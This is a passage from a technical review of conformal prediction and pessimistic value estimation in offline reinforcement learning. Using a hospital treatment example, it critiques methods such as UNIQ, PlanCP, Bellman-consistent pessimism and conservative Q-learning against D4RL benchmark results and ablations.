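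The claim can fail. Suppose outcomes are deterministic, each state has one recorded treatment, and the three networks miss the true value by −10, 0 and +10 in every state. Their average is exactly right, so every residual is zero, and so is q̂. But σ is about 8, so the disagreement exceeds q̂ in every state. Conversely, u(s) is zero wherever the networks give the same wrong value. Upadhyay acknowledges that the usefulness of u(s) depends on how well disagreement and residuals correlate.

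Even the guarantee for residuals is no longer exact after the first calibration. In the version given by the equations, the calibration transitions influence q̂, which influences the networks whose residuals the next calibration measures. Upadhyay also chooses κ using returns in the calibration set, which affects the networks in both versions. Because q̂ and κ are only a few numbers, the distortion may be small, but a new transition is no longer exchangeable with the calibration transitions. Neighbouring transitions from one trajectory are also dependent. Even if the guarantee held, small residuals would not rule out large value errors.

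### Nine benchmark datasets

Upadhyay tested UNIQ on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for offline learning. There are three datasets for each of three simulated robots, which learn to run, hop or walk. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training that policy, and "medium-expert" adds an expert's recordings to the medium data. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. The UNIQ scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

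| Dataset | IQL | UNIQ | ReBRAC | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.3 | 48.9 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 44.5 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 94.7 | 94.8 | 103.8 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.5 | 75.6 | 102.3 | 101.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.4 | 101.6 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.4 | 111.8 | 109.5 | 105.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 80.9 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 93.4 |
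| Walker2d, medium-replay | 82.2 | 89.4 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.7 | 112.9 | 111.9 | 114.8 |
| Average | 81.6 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 92.9 |

UNIQ scores higher than IQL on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 8.1 points. ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and EDAC, which uses a large ensemble of Q-networks, both have higher average scores than UNIQ. EDAC's advantage comes from the HalfCheetah data and Hopper medium, and UNIQ scores higher on three of the other five datasets. Upadhyay emphasises that UNIQ needs about 250 MB of graphics memory, compared with an estimated 2,500 MB for EDAC, and doesn't claim that UNIQ has the best scores.

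The comparison with IQL is weaker than UNIQ's nine wins out of nine suggest, because Upadhyay ran only UNIQ and took the other scores from published reports. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer*, list an average of 76.5 for IQL on the same nine datasets. That is 5 points below the figure in Upadhyay's table, a larger gap than UNIQ's average lead over IQL, which is less than 4 points. The tables also omit the spread between seeds. One caption labels the UNIQ scores "on best", which could mean the best point in each training run, while another labels them as scores from the end of training. Picking the best point would raise the scores, but it requires testing the policy in the simulator, and a hospital can't run such tests on patients.

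### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Upadhyay ran ablations on four of the datasets with a single seed. The paper reports them in two tables, which together give these scores:

| Version | κ | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
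| Without calibration | 1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 | 45.2 |
| Fixed expectile | 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 49.0 |
| One network per level | 1 | 45.0 | 59.1 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 59.1 |
| Calibrated, "κ = 0" row | 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Calibrated, "no pessimism" row | 0 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 56.1 |
| "Full" method | mixed | 45.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.4 |

On Hopper medium-replay with κ = 1, Upadhyay's method scores 13.7 with calibration and 16.1 without it. Upadhyay argues in the main text that calibration is critical by comparing this 16.1 with a calibrated score of 59.3, but the 59.3 comes from a run with κ = 0. In the appendix, Upadhyay concedes that both versions collapse at κ = 1 and says that calibration helps at κ = 0.5, but neither table includes an uncalibrated run at κ = 0.5.

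At κ = 1, calibration raises the average over all four datasets by just under 3 points. This gain is hard to distinguish from noise, because the two rows with κ = 0 differ by 7.8 points on Walker2d even though they appear to have the same settings and seed. A fixed expectile, which does not use q̂, has a slightly higher average than the calibrated version.

The choice of κ matters far more. Removing the direct penalty raises the score on Hopper medium-replay from about 14 to nearly 60. UNIQ subtracts κσ at every step, so the penalties add up, and calibration can't limit them because they don't contain q̂. Upadhyay therefore has to tune κ for each dataset, although conformal prediction could have set it. Upadhyay says that returns in the calibration data guide this choice, but those returns measure the performance of the behaviour policy, not of a new policy trained with a given κ.

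The version with one network per level is a useful control. With only one network there is no disagreement to measure, so σ and u are zero everywhere, the direct penalty vanishes, and q̂ has no effect. This version averages 59.1, practically the same as the full method. Upadhyay calls this an artifact of the chosen κ and datasets. That may be right, but the table of nine datasets can't test it because it doesn't include a version with one network.

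Two of the paper's other conclusions depend on rows that mix settings. The "full" row is labeled as using κ = 0 for Hopper medium-replay and κ = 0.5 for the other three datasets, but the scores for those three are identical to the ones from the κ = 1 run. With the κ = 0.5 scores, the row's average would be about 57.5, no better than the 57.7 from using κ = 0 on every dataset. The paper's preference for three networks per level over five is based on averages of 58.9 and 47.2, but the three-network average includes a score from κ = 0, while the five-network run used κ = 1 throughout. With κ = 1 on all four datasets, three networks average 47.5 and five average 47.2.

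The ablation runs may have been trained differently from the main runs. In the ablations, the full method scores 59.3 on Hopper medium-replay with one seed, while the main table reports an average of 101.6 over three seeds, including that one. If the training was the same, the other two seeds would have to average about 123. Shorter training could explain the difference, because the learning curve for this dataset stays low until about 700,000 steps. UNIQ may well improve on IQL, but these experiments don't show that conformal calibration is the reason. A proper test would run both versions with the same κ and training length, over several seeds.

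### Removing options before comparing values

Other methods use the quantile to remove some options, then choose the remaining option with the highest value. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, do this for ventilators in intensive care. They used the records of 29,270 patients, divided into four-hour windows. In each window, the learner chooses among 343 combinations of three ventilator settings.

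One network estimates the Q-values, and another estimates P(a|s), the probability that doctors would choose combination a for a patient in state s. For each window in the calibration set, the nonconformity score is 1 − P(a|s) for the combination that the doctor chose. For a new patient, the learner considers only combinations whose score is at most the threshold q̂, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. If q̂ is 0.97, for example, a combination needs a probability of at least 3 per cent to qualify. If doctors spread their choices evenly over 50 combinations in some state, each has a probability of 2 per cent and none qualifies, so the method needs a fallback for such states.

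If the calibration windows and the new one are exchangeable, the available combinations include the doctor's own choice with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not bound the patient's outcome. Still, restricting the choice to these combinations addresses a weakness of penalties based on disagreement between networks, because it excludes a rarely used treatment even if every network confidently overestimates its value, provided that P(a|s) is accurate for rare choices.

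The filter limits which actions the learner can choose, but the Q-network trains with a standard loss whose targets use the highest estimate among all 343 combinations. Overestimates can therefore still spread to the estimates for earlier actions. In the earlier example with treatments A, B and C, the filter would stop the policy from choosing the untried treatment C, but the estimate for A would remain 40.5 points too high.

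Eghbali and colleagues report a higher 90-day survival rate for their policy than for the doctors' policy, behaviour cloning (which imitates the recorded actions) and methods that keep a policy close to the data. They also report that the recommended settings stayed within clinically safe ranges. The evaluation used records of patients whom the new policy never treated, so its survival rate is an estimate that depends on the estimation method.

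#### Filtering the history

Gautam and colleagues filter the history used by a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a desired return. The model learns from recorded histories, but in use its own actions become part of the history, which can then drift away from anything in the data.

To detect this, they train the model to predict the next state as well. The score is the model's average squared prediction error over the last ten steps, and the threshold is the conformal quantile at α = 0.05 on held-out trajectories. At each step the model proposes up to four actions, one each from histories of the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method discards proposals from histories whose recent error exceeds the threshold, and a separately trained Q-network picks the best of the rest. If no history passes, the method uses the action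 proposed from the shortest history.

Gautam and colleagues claim no coverage guarantee. Successive scores share most of their ten steps, the model's actions affect the states it later encounters, and those actions differ from the behaviour policy's. The conformal formula also barely changes the threshold. With 1,000 held-out scores, it selects the 951st smallest, whereas an ordinary 95th percentile would be the 950th.

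The main comparison used the same trained model, Q-network and candidate histories with and without the filter. In a simulated maze (Maze2D medium), the filter cut the longest run of steps with error above the threshold to about an eighth of its length and raised the score. The higher score is better evidence that the filter helps, because the method selects histories by the same error and so shorter runs are partly a result of its design. Always switching to the shortest history when the error was high did less well.

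Across the benchmarks, the gains were largest in long tasks. In the same maze, the full method scored 66.1 over three seeds, against 60.3 for the best comparison method. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot (AntMaze medium-diverse), it scored 60.0, twice the score of a competing transformer but less than the 70.0 listed for IQL. On the nine datasets that Upadhyay used, it averaged 86.3. This doesn't show that it is better than UNIQ, because the two papers list very different scores for the same IQL baseline.

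The filter also differs from a pessimistic bound because it uses prediction errors from steps the model has already taken. These errors can show that a history has become unreliable, but not that the proposed action has little support in the data. To guard against poorly supported actions, Gautam and colleagues rely on training that keeps actions close to the recorded ones.

### Intervals that hardly affect the choice

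Some methods calculate a conformal interval that has little effect on which action is chosen. The RL-CP Fusion project's web page *Conformal Q-Learning* describes a method that puts an interval around each Q-value and uses its width as a penalty when training both the Q-network and the policy. The project's *Conformal Prediction* page gives the interval as Q̂(s,a) ± q̂, where q̂ is a quantile of the absolute differences between predicted and "observed" Q-values.

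This interval has the same width for every state and action, although the page says it is narrower where there is more data. Subtracting a constant width leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The width could vary if each group of states and actions had its own quantile, which the project describes as an extension. The guarantee is also more limited than the pages suggest. Q-values can't be observed, so it applies to whatever number stands in for them in the calibration data. RL-CP Fusion reports results at least comparable to two standard methods on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, but gives no figures.

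An earlier method, PlanCP, plans with a diffusion model, which generates a whole trajectory by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a conformal quantile at two points, one of them during training. They measured how far each generated trajectory was from the recorded one and added the conformal quantile of these distances, at α = 0.1, to the training loss, which makes the model reduce its larger errors. This quantile has no coverage guarantee, because the model trains on the same trajectories and is trained to lower the quantile itself.

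After training, they ran the planner in the simulator, used a fifth of the runs for calibration and computed an interval for the reward of a further run. The planner generated these runs, so the usual problem of a changed policy doesn't arise. But a hospital couldn't collect them without treating patients under the new policy, and the interval is computed too late to influence any choice. Its formula leaves out a tenth of the runs at each end, so it covers about 80 per cent of new runs instead of the intended 90. With 99 calibration runs, for example, the interval extends from the 10th to the 90th smallest reward, which contains a new reward with probability 80/100.

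In three simulated mazes, PlanCP had an average reward of 125.3, compared with 119.5 for Diffuser, the same kind of planner without the quantile term. On six D4RL datasets, the average rose from 67.6 to 68.6, and every individual gain was smaller than the reported spread. The intervals became narrower in six of the nine tests and wider in the other three. In two of the mazes, the whole interval lies above the average reward, which can happen if slightly less than a tenth of the runs fail badly.

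### A guarantee for the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) keep a statistical guarantee by applying it to the training data. Their setting has a cost as well as a reward, and a trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. They learn a safety score from comparisons of short clips and use it to rank whole recorded trajectories. They then train a policy to imitate the trajectories that score above a threshold.

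The threshold is set using 200 trajectories drawn at random from the dataset and checked to find which are unsafe. The method, Learn-then-Test, is distribution-free like conformal prediction, but it tests hypotheses instead of taking a quantile. Starting with the strictest threshold, it tests the hypothesis that more than 25 per cent of the selected trajectories are unsafe, and moves to looser thresholds as long as it can reject that hypothesis at the 10 per cent level.

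The strictest threshold keeps the top 15 per cent of trajectories, so about 30 of the 200 labelled ones fall in the selection. In a large dataset, the selection passes this first test if four or fewer of those 30 are unsafe. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the probability of finding four or fewer would be 0.098. If the first test fails, the procedure certifies no selection and returns a cautious one instead.

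The probability of certifying a selection with more than 25 per cent unsafe trajectories is at most 10 per cent. This bound holds exactly, because Haroon and Fleming draw the labelled trajectories at random from a fixed set, which a new policy can't change. But the policy may still be unsafe, because it can make mistakes that no recorded trajectory contains, so they measure its cost separately in simulation.

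On fifteen simulated tasks with cost limits, the resulting policies stayed within the limit on twelve. Imitating the trajectories known to be safe also succeeded on twelve, but requires a label for every trajectory. Using a classifier trained only on the 200 labels succeeded on eleven. The procedure issued a certificate on four tasks, so eight of the twelve successes came from uncertified selections.

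## How cautious to be, and how conformal caution compares with other kinds

The three treatments from the penalty example have estimates of 10, 12 and 9 and uncertainty scales σ of 1, 4 and 0.5. With q̂ = 1.5, their bounds are 8.5, 6 and 8.25, so the hospital picks the first treatment. Raising q̂ to 2.5 changes the bounds to 7.5, 2 and 7.75, so the hospital now picks the third treatment, which has the lowest estimate.

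The hospital controls q̂ through α. If the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, the hospital picks the second treatment for any α above 0.25, the first for α between 0.023 and 0.25, and the third for any smaller α. At α = 0.5, q̂ is zero and the hospital picks the treatment with the highest estimate. Above 0.5, q̂ is negative, so a larger σ makes the hospital more likely to pick a treatment. As α approaches zero, the estimates stop affecting the choice and the hospital picks the treatment with the smallest σ.

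The same α can lead to different choices on different data. At α = 0.05, normally distributed scores give a q̂ of 1.64, and the hospital picks the first treatment. If large errors are more common, as in a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, q̂ is 2.35 and the hospital picks the third.

### Failures and losses

α limits how often a bound fails, but not how much the hospital loses when it does. If a bound fails for one patient in ten, by 1 point each time, the average shortfall is 0.1 points per patient. If it fails for one patient in fifty, by 100 points each time, the average shortfall is 2 points, although α is five times smaller.

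A smaller α doesn't always reduce the loss either. The table shows the hospital's loss under two sets of true values, with normal scores.

| True values | α = 0.3 (second treatment) | α = 0.1 (first treatment) | α = 0.01 (third treatment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5, 6.5, 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8.6, 11, 9 | 0 | 2.4 | 2 |

The usual level of 0.1 is best in the first case and worst in the second. This level is a convention from prediction, and the coverage guarantee doesn't make it suitable for choosing treatments.

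A hospital could work out a sensible level if it knew what a failure costs. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study treatments with mean rewards between 0 and 1, where a mistake costs at most 1. If the best of k treatments has n records, they limit the expected loss of the pessimism rule to

√(8 log(k/δ)/n) + δ,

where δ is the probability that any of the margins fails. A smaller δ reduces the second term but increases the first. With two treatments, the sum is smallest at δ ≈ 0.12 for n = 50 and at δ ≈ 0.009 for n = 5,000. More data therefore justifies a stricter level. But n counts the records of the *best* treatment, and the hospital doesn't know which one that is.

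### Dividing the records between training and calibration

The model can't learn from records in the calibration set. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, and the part of the model's error that comes from lack of data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training records, as it is for simple averages. Holding back 1,000 records for calibration raises this error by 5 per cent, and coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Holding back half the records raises the error by 41 per cent and reduces the standard deviation only to 0.4 points.

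With a single quantile, the calibration set is used to estimate only one number, q̂. Once q̂ is reasonably stable, additional records are usually more useful for training.

If 40 of the 10,000 records concern a rare treatment, a random tenth of the data contains about four of them, which is too few for a separate quantile at α = 0.1. The hospital should therefore split each treatment's records separately. Using nine of the 40 for calibration raises the error of that treatment's estimate by 14 per cent and leaves its coverage with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Using 19 raises the error by 38 per cent and reduces the standard deviation to 6.5 points. Neither option is good, and no other split would make up for having so few records.

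### Tuning α without trying the policy

An engineer with a simulator can train a policy at several values of α and keep the policy with the highest return in simulation, but a hospital has to compare such policies using only its records.

The model itself can't be used to choose how cautious to be. The treatments chosen at q̂ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have estimates of 12, 10 and 9, so the least cautious choice has the highest estimate. It also has the highest lower bound, at 10, compared with 8.5 at q̂ = 1.5 and 7.75 at q̂ = 2.5. A larger penalty lowers every bound, so picking the α with the highest bound always means picking the least caution.

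The hospital can instead estimate each candidate's value from further records it has set aside. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* recommends such a check before deploying a learned policy. For linear models, it also gives an error bound that grows with the mismatch between the target policy and the behaviour policy. Less cautious policies usually differ more from the doctors' choices, so their value estimates tend to be the least reliable.

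Suppose a cautious policy is worth 60 and its estimate has a standard error of 1, while a bold policy is worth 55 and its estimate has a standard error of 10. The bold policy gets the higher estimate 31 per cent of the time. With five such bold policies and independent errors, at least one gets a higher estimate than the cautious policy about 84 per cent of the time. Tuning α by these estimates then brings back the selection error that pessimism was meant to prevent. The hospital could compare lower bounds on the policies' values instead, but this requires another failure probability. Choosing among policies is still easier than choosing among treatments, because the bounds have to hold for only a handful of policies rather than for every treatment in every state.

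Choosing α after looking at the calibration scores is a smaller problem. With 1,000 independent scores, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with probability 0.9 that coverage is at most 3.4 percentage points below its target for every α at once.

A fixed level of caution can work badly. *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) subtracts 1.5 times the disagreement of five Q-networks from the estimated value and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. It was trained on 3,030 transitions from the CartPole pole-balancing task, where the highest return is about 500. The policy's return came close to the maximum, then fell to 200.5 by the end of training, below ordinary Q-learning without a penalty (284.1) and far below imitation of the recorded actions (499.7).

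Chatterjee recommends stronger penalties and stopping early, based on the curve of returns during training. That curve came from running the policy in the simulator, which a hospital can't do. A hospital could monitor the networks' disagreement, which rose as the returns fell, but a single run doesn't show how reliable that warning would be.

Another approach is to learn the size of the penalty during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed weight is hard to set because too much caution prevents the policy from improving and too little leaves overestimated Q-values uncorrected. They penalise unfamiliar actions by ω times the disagreement H between networks, and adjust ω by minimising ω multiplied by the average gap between the Q-value and its penalised target. But that gap is ωH, so the loss is ω²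 times the average disagreement. This loss does not measure whether the policy earns more reward, and minimising it can only push ω towards zero. The remaining caution then depends on the starting value of ω and on how fast it falls.

### When pessimism loses

The finding mentioned earlier, that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices share nearly the best possible worst case, comes from Xiao and colleagues. They consider rules that pick the treatment with the highest value of

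average + b/√n_a,

where n_a is the number of records of treatment a. A negative b gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive b gives optimism. For every b within the usual confidence margin, the worst-case loss is at most proportional to 1/√n_min, apart from logarithms, where n_min is the number of records of the least-used treatment. No rule can do much better. If a treatment has only four records, the data can't show whether it is somewhat better or worse than the others, and this uncertainty alone determines the worst case.

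Pessimism needs many records of at least one good treatment. Optimism does well if the doctors recorded all the bad treatments thoroughly, because it then picks a good one that they rarely recorded. In simulations with 100 treatments, pessimism did better when the data contained many records of the best or tenth-best treatment and few of the others, and optimism did better when the best treatment, or the ten best, had very few records.

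Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many treatments. Suppose doctors recorded a random half of them thoroughly. Optimism has the better guarantee only if that half contains exactly the worst treatments. The probability of this is 1/2 with two treatments but 1/252 with ten. In practice, doctors don't choose treatments at random. If they mostly prescribe what works, that favours pessimism further, but a new drug would have few records even if it were better.

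No rule comes close to the best on every problem. For any rule, Xiao and colleagues construct problems where its loss is many times that of another rule with a near-optimal worst case, and this ratio grows without limit as the amount of data grows. But they find one criterion that favours pessimism. It divides each loss by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value, so large losses count for less when the data contain little information about that treatment, which is where pessimism does badly.

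A hospital could also aim for the best average over all the problems it considers plausible. *Bayesian* methods describe these problems with a prior, a probability distribution over the treatments' true values, and update it with the data. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) proves that choosing the treatment with the highest posterior mean, its expected value given the data, minimizes the average loss. A penalty can only make this average worse, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) confirms in simulations.

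The simulated problems came from the prior the method assumed, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The pessimistic rule in the comparison was also very cautious. With ten features and a failure probability of 0.1, its formula subtracts 4.9 posterior standard deviations.

The posterior mean already contains some caution. Suppose the prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and single outcomes also have a standard deviation of 10. A treatment with one record of 90 then has a posterior mean of 70, while a treatment that averages 72 over 100 records has a posterior mean of 71.8. The hospital picks the second treatment without subtracting anything, even though the first has the higher raw average.

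### One bound at the start

Some of the harm from pessimism comes from applying it separately at every state and action. Suppose a treatment leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. We know from the records that the two states are worth 50 on average, but not whether X is worth 60 and Y 40 or the reverse. This can happen when a model describes both states through shared features. The lower bound for each state is 40, so a method that bounds every state separately values the treatment at 40, even though it is worth 50 in both cases.

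Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by bounding only the value of a whole policy in the starting state:

1. For each candidate policy, keep every value function whose estimated Bellman error on the data is at most a threshold ε.
2. Find the lowest value that any of these functions gives the policy at the start.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

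Their estimate of the Bellman error also accounts for randomness in the next state. They take a function's average squared residual and subtract the smallest average that any function in the model class achieves on the same targets. In the earlier example, where the next state was worth 100 or 0, the correct value of 45 had residuals of 45 or −45. Its average squared residual is 2,025, but no other value has a smaller one, so its estimated error is zero.

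If the kept functions include the true value function or a good approximation, the method does worse than any other policy by at most the gap between the highest and lowest starting values that the kept functions give that other policy. For linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs about 1/d as much data as Jin and colleagues' pointwise penalties, where d is the number of features.

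Choosing the threshold ε again means deciding how cautious to be. Its theoretical value includes the approximation error of the model class, which is unknown in practice. The rest of ε can also be large. With returns between 0 and 1, a million value functions, a million policies and a failure probability of 0.1, it is 0.42 for 10,000 transitions. This allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.65, which rules out very little. With a million transitions, the allowed error falls to 0.065. The exact method also requires too much computation, so Xie and colleagues add a practical version with a slightly weaker guarantee.

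A conformal quantile of single residuals can't set ε, because ε limits the average error over the dataset, while the quantile limits one new error. Conformal methods for whole returns are closer to Xie and colleagues' idea because they also place a single bound at the start, but they bound one patient's return rather than the policy's mean return.

### Comparison with other penalties

**Concentration bounds** limit how far an average can be from its true mean, given assumptions about the noise. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* compares Hoeffding-type margins, which depend on the range of possible outcomes, with Bernstein-type margins, which also use the variance and are usually smaller. The table shows 90 per cent penalties for a single treatment given to similar patients, with scores between 0 and 100 and a known standard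 deviation of 10. The conformal column is for scores that are also roughly normal.

| Records | Hoeffding, for the mean | Bernstein, for the mean | Conformal, for the next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 38 | ∞ |
| 10 | 34 | 14 | 15 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

With ten records, the conformal penalty is less than half the Hoeffding penalty, even though the conformal penalty bounds a single outcome. With more data, concentration bounds such as Hoeffding's are much tighter than the conformal bound because they bound the mean.

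Concentration bounds are also much better suited to guarantees that hold for every state and action at once. With 1,000 states and five treatments, making all 5,000 Hoeffding margins hold together with probability 0.9 makes each about 2.2 times as wide as a single margin that holds with that probability. Splitting α = 0.1 evenly among 5,000 conformal bounds gives each a level of 0.00002, which requires 49,999 calibration records per state and treatment. Conformal prediction assumes nothing about rare errors, so it needs enough data to observe them. But concentration bounds need repeated records of the same state or a structure such as linearity, and the hospital with two hundred measurements per patient has neither.

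**Ensembles** work with any network but provide no guarantee, and the networks may all give the same wrong value. Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, also object to the computation needed to train several networks and to the ad hoc size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues address shared errors by sampling actions from the current policy during training and penalising those that are unusual under a separate density model. On fifteen D4RL datasets, their method averaged 84.5, compared with 75.0 for an earlier ensemble method and 66.7 for conservative Q-learning. On the nine datasets used for UNIQ, its average works out at 96.1, compared with UNIQ's 85.2, though the scores come from different papers.

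**Bayesian credible bounds** subtract a multiple of the posterior standard deviation or use a low posterior quantile. They can bound the mean directly, and for an action without data the bound comes from the prior. But if the prior or the noise model is wrong, the stated probability is wrong too, and the posterior can rarely be computed exactly for large networks.

Chatterjee's method changed a lot between theory and practice. In a gridworld with 36 states, it used margins based on record counts and scored 0.63, compared with 0.32 for imitation and −0.20 for Q-learning without a penalty. The CartPole version, which performed badly, used disagreement between networks instead of counts.

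Even the theory for small problems has a gap. Chatterjee claims to prove that each round of calculation shrinks errors by a factor of γ, but the steps of the proof only establish a factor of γ(1 + m), where m is the margin for transitions. With the gridworld's γ of 0.97 and a failure probability of 0.1, this factor is below 1 only if every state and action has more than about 16,000 records, counting those implied by the prior, and the whole dataset has about 15,000. Multiplying the margin by the largest possible return, instead of the largest current estimate, would repair this step but make the penalty larger.

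Valdettaro and colleagues put the caution into the prior instead. Their prior assumes that every action is poor, and the hospital then acts on the posterior mean. They prove that, in deterministic problems with finitely many states, a sufficiently low and vague prior makes every action whose value the data determines rank above every action whose value it doesn't. This would have stopped the policy from choosing the untried treatment C in the earlier example. The large-scale version adds one term to the training loss. It outperformed similarly simple methods on robot benchmarks, but it wasn't compared with ensembles. The user still has to choose how low to set the prior.

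**Conservative Q-learning**, or CQL, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss with a weight c on this term. If each state and action has its own Q-value, setting the derivative to zero gives

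Q(s,a) = target − c·[π_target(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1].

The penalty is therefore c × (the action's density ratio − 1). If the doctors gave a treatment to 10 per cent of patients and the new policy always gives it, the penalty is 9c. If the new policy uses an action less often than the doctors did, that action gets a bonus, so the bound applies to the policy's average value in a state and not to each action.

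The penalty doesn't depend on the number of records, so ten operations among 100 patients lead to the same penalty as a million among ten million. The hospital also has to choose c, and Kim and Oh cite several studies in which performance was highly sensitive to it. Their own method replaces the one-step target with returns over many recorded steps. This amounts to estimating the value of a mixed policy that follows the doctors with probability λ and the new policy otherwise. They report better results than one-step methods on D4RL and stable performance over a wide range of c, but λ is another setting that controls caution.

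| Source of caution | Main assumption | What it bounds | Action without support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal quantile | Exchangeable scores, or correct weights | One outcome, on average over cases | Excluded with separate quantiles; otherwise depends on σ | Held-out records, little computing |
| Concentration bound | Limited noise, plus few states or a known structure | Mean value, everywhere at once | Large penalty by construction | No held-out records, little computing |
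| Ensemble | Networks disagree where they are wrong | Nothing guaranteed | Small penalty if the networks agree | Several networks, a penalty weight to tune |
| Bayesian credible bound | Correct prior and noise model | Mean value | Falls back on the prior | Often needs approximations |
| Conservative Q-learning | Large enough weight c | Policy's average value in a state | Penalty grows with the density ratio | One extra loss term, a weight to tune |

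Conformal prediction can also set the scale of another method's penalty, but the result depends heavily on what that method measures. Suppose a common treatment has 900 training records and a rare one has nine, the calibration records are in the same proportion, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. If the hospital uses σ = 1/√n_a, as in a count-based margin, calibration at α = 0.1 gives penalties of about 12.8 points for the common treatment and 128 for the rare one. If σ instead describes the full uncertainty about the next outcome, which is proportional to √(1 + 1/n_a), the penalties are 12.8 and 13.5. Both choices give 90 per cent marginal coverage, but the first practically rules out the rare treatment, while the second penalises it only slightly more than the common one.
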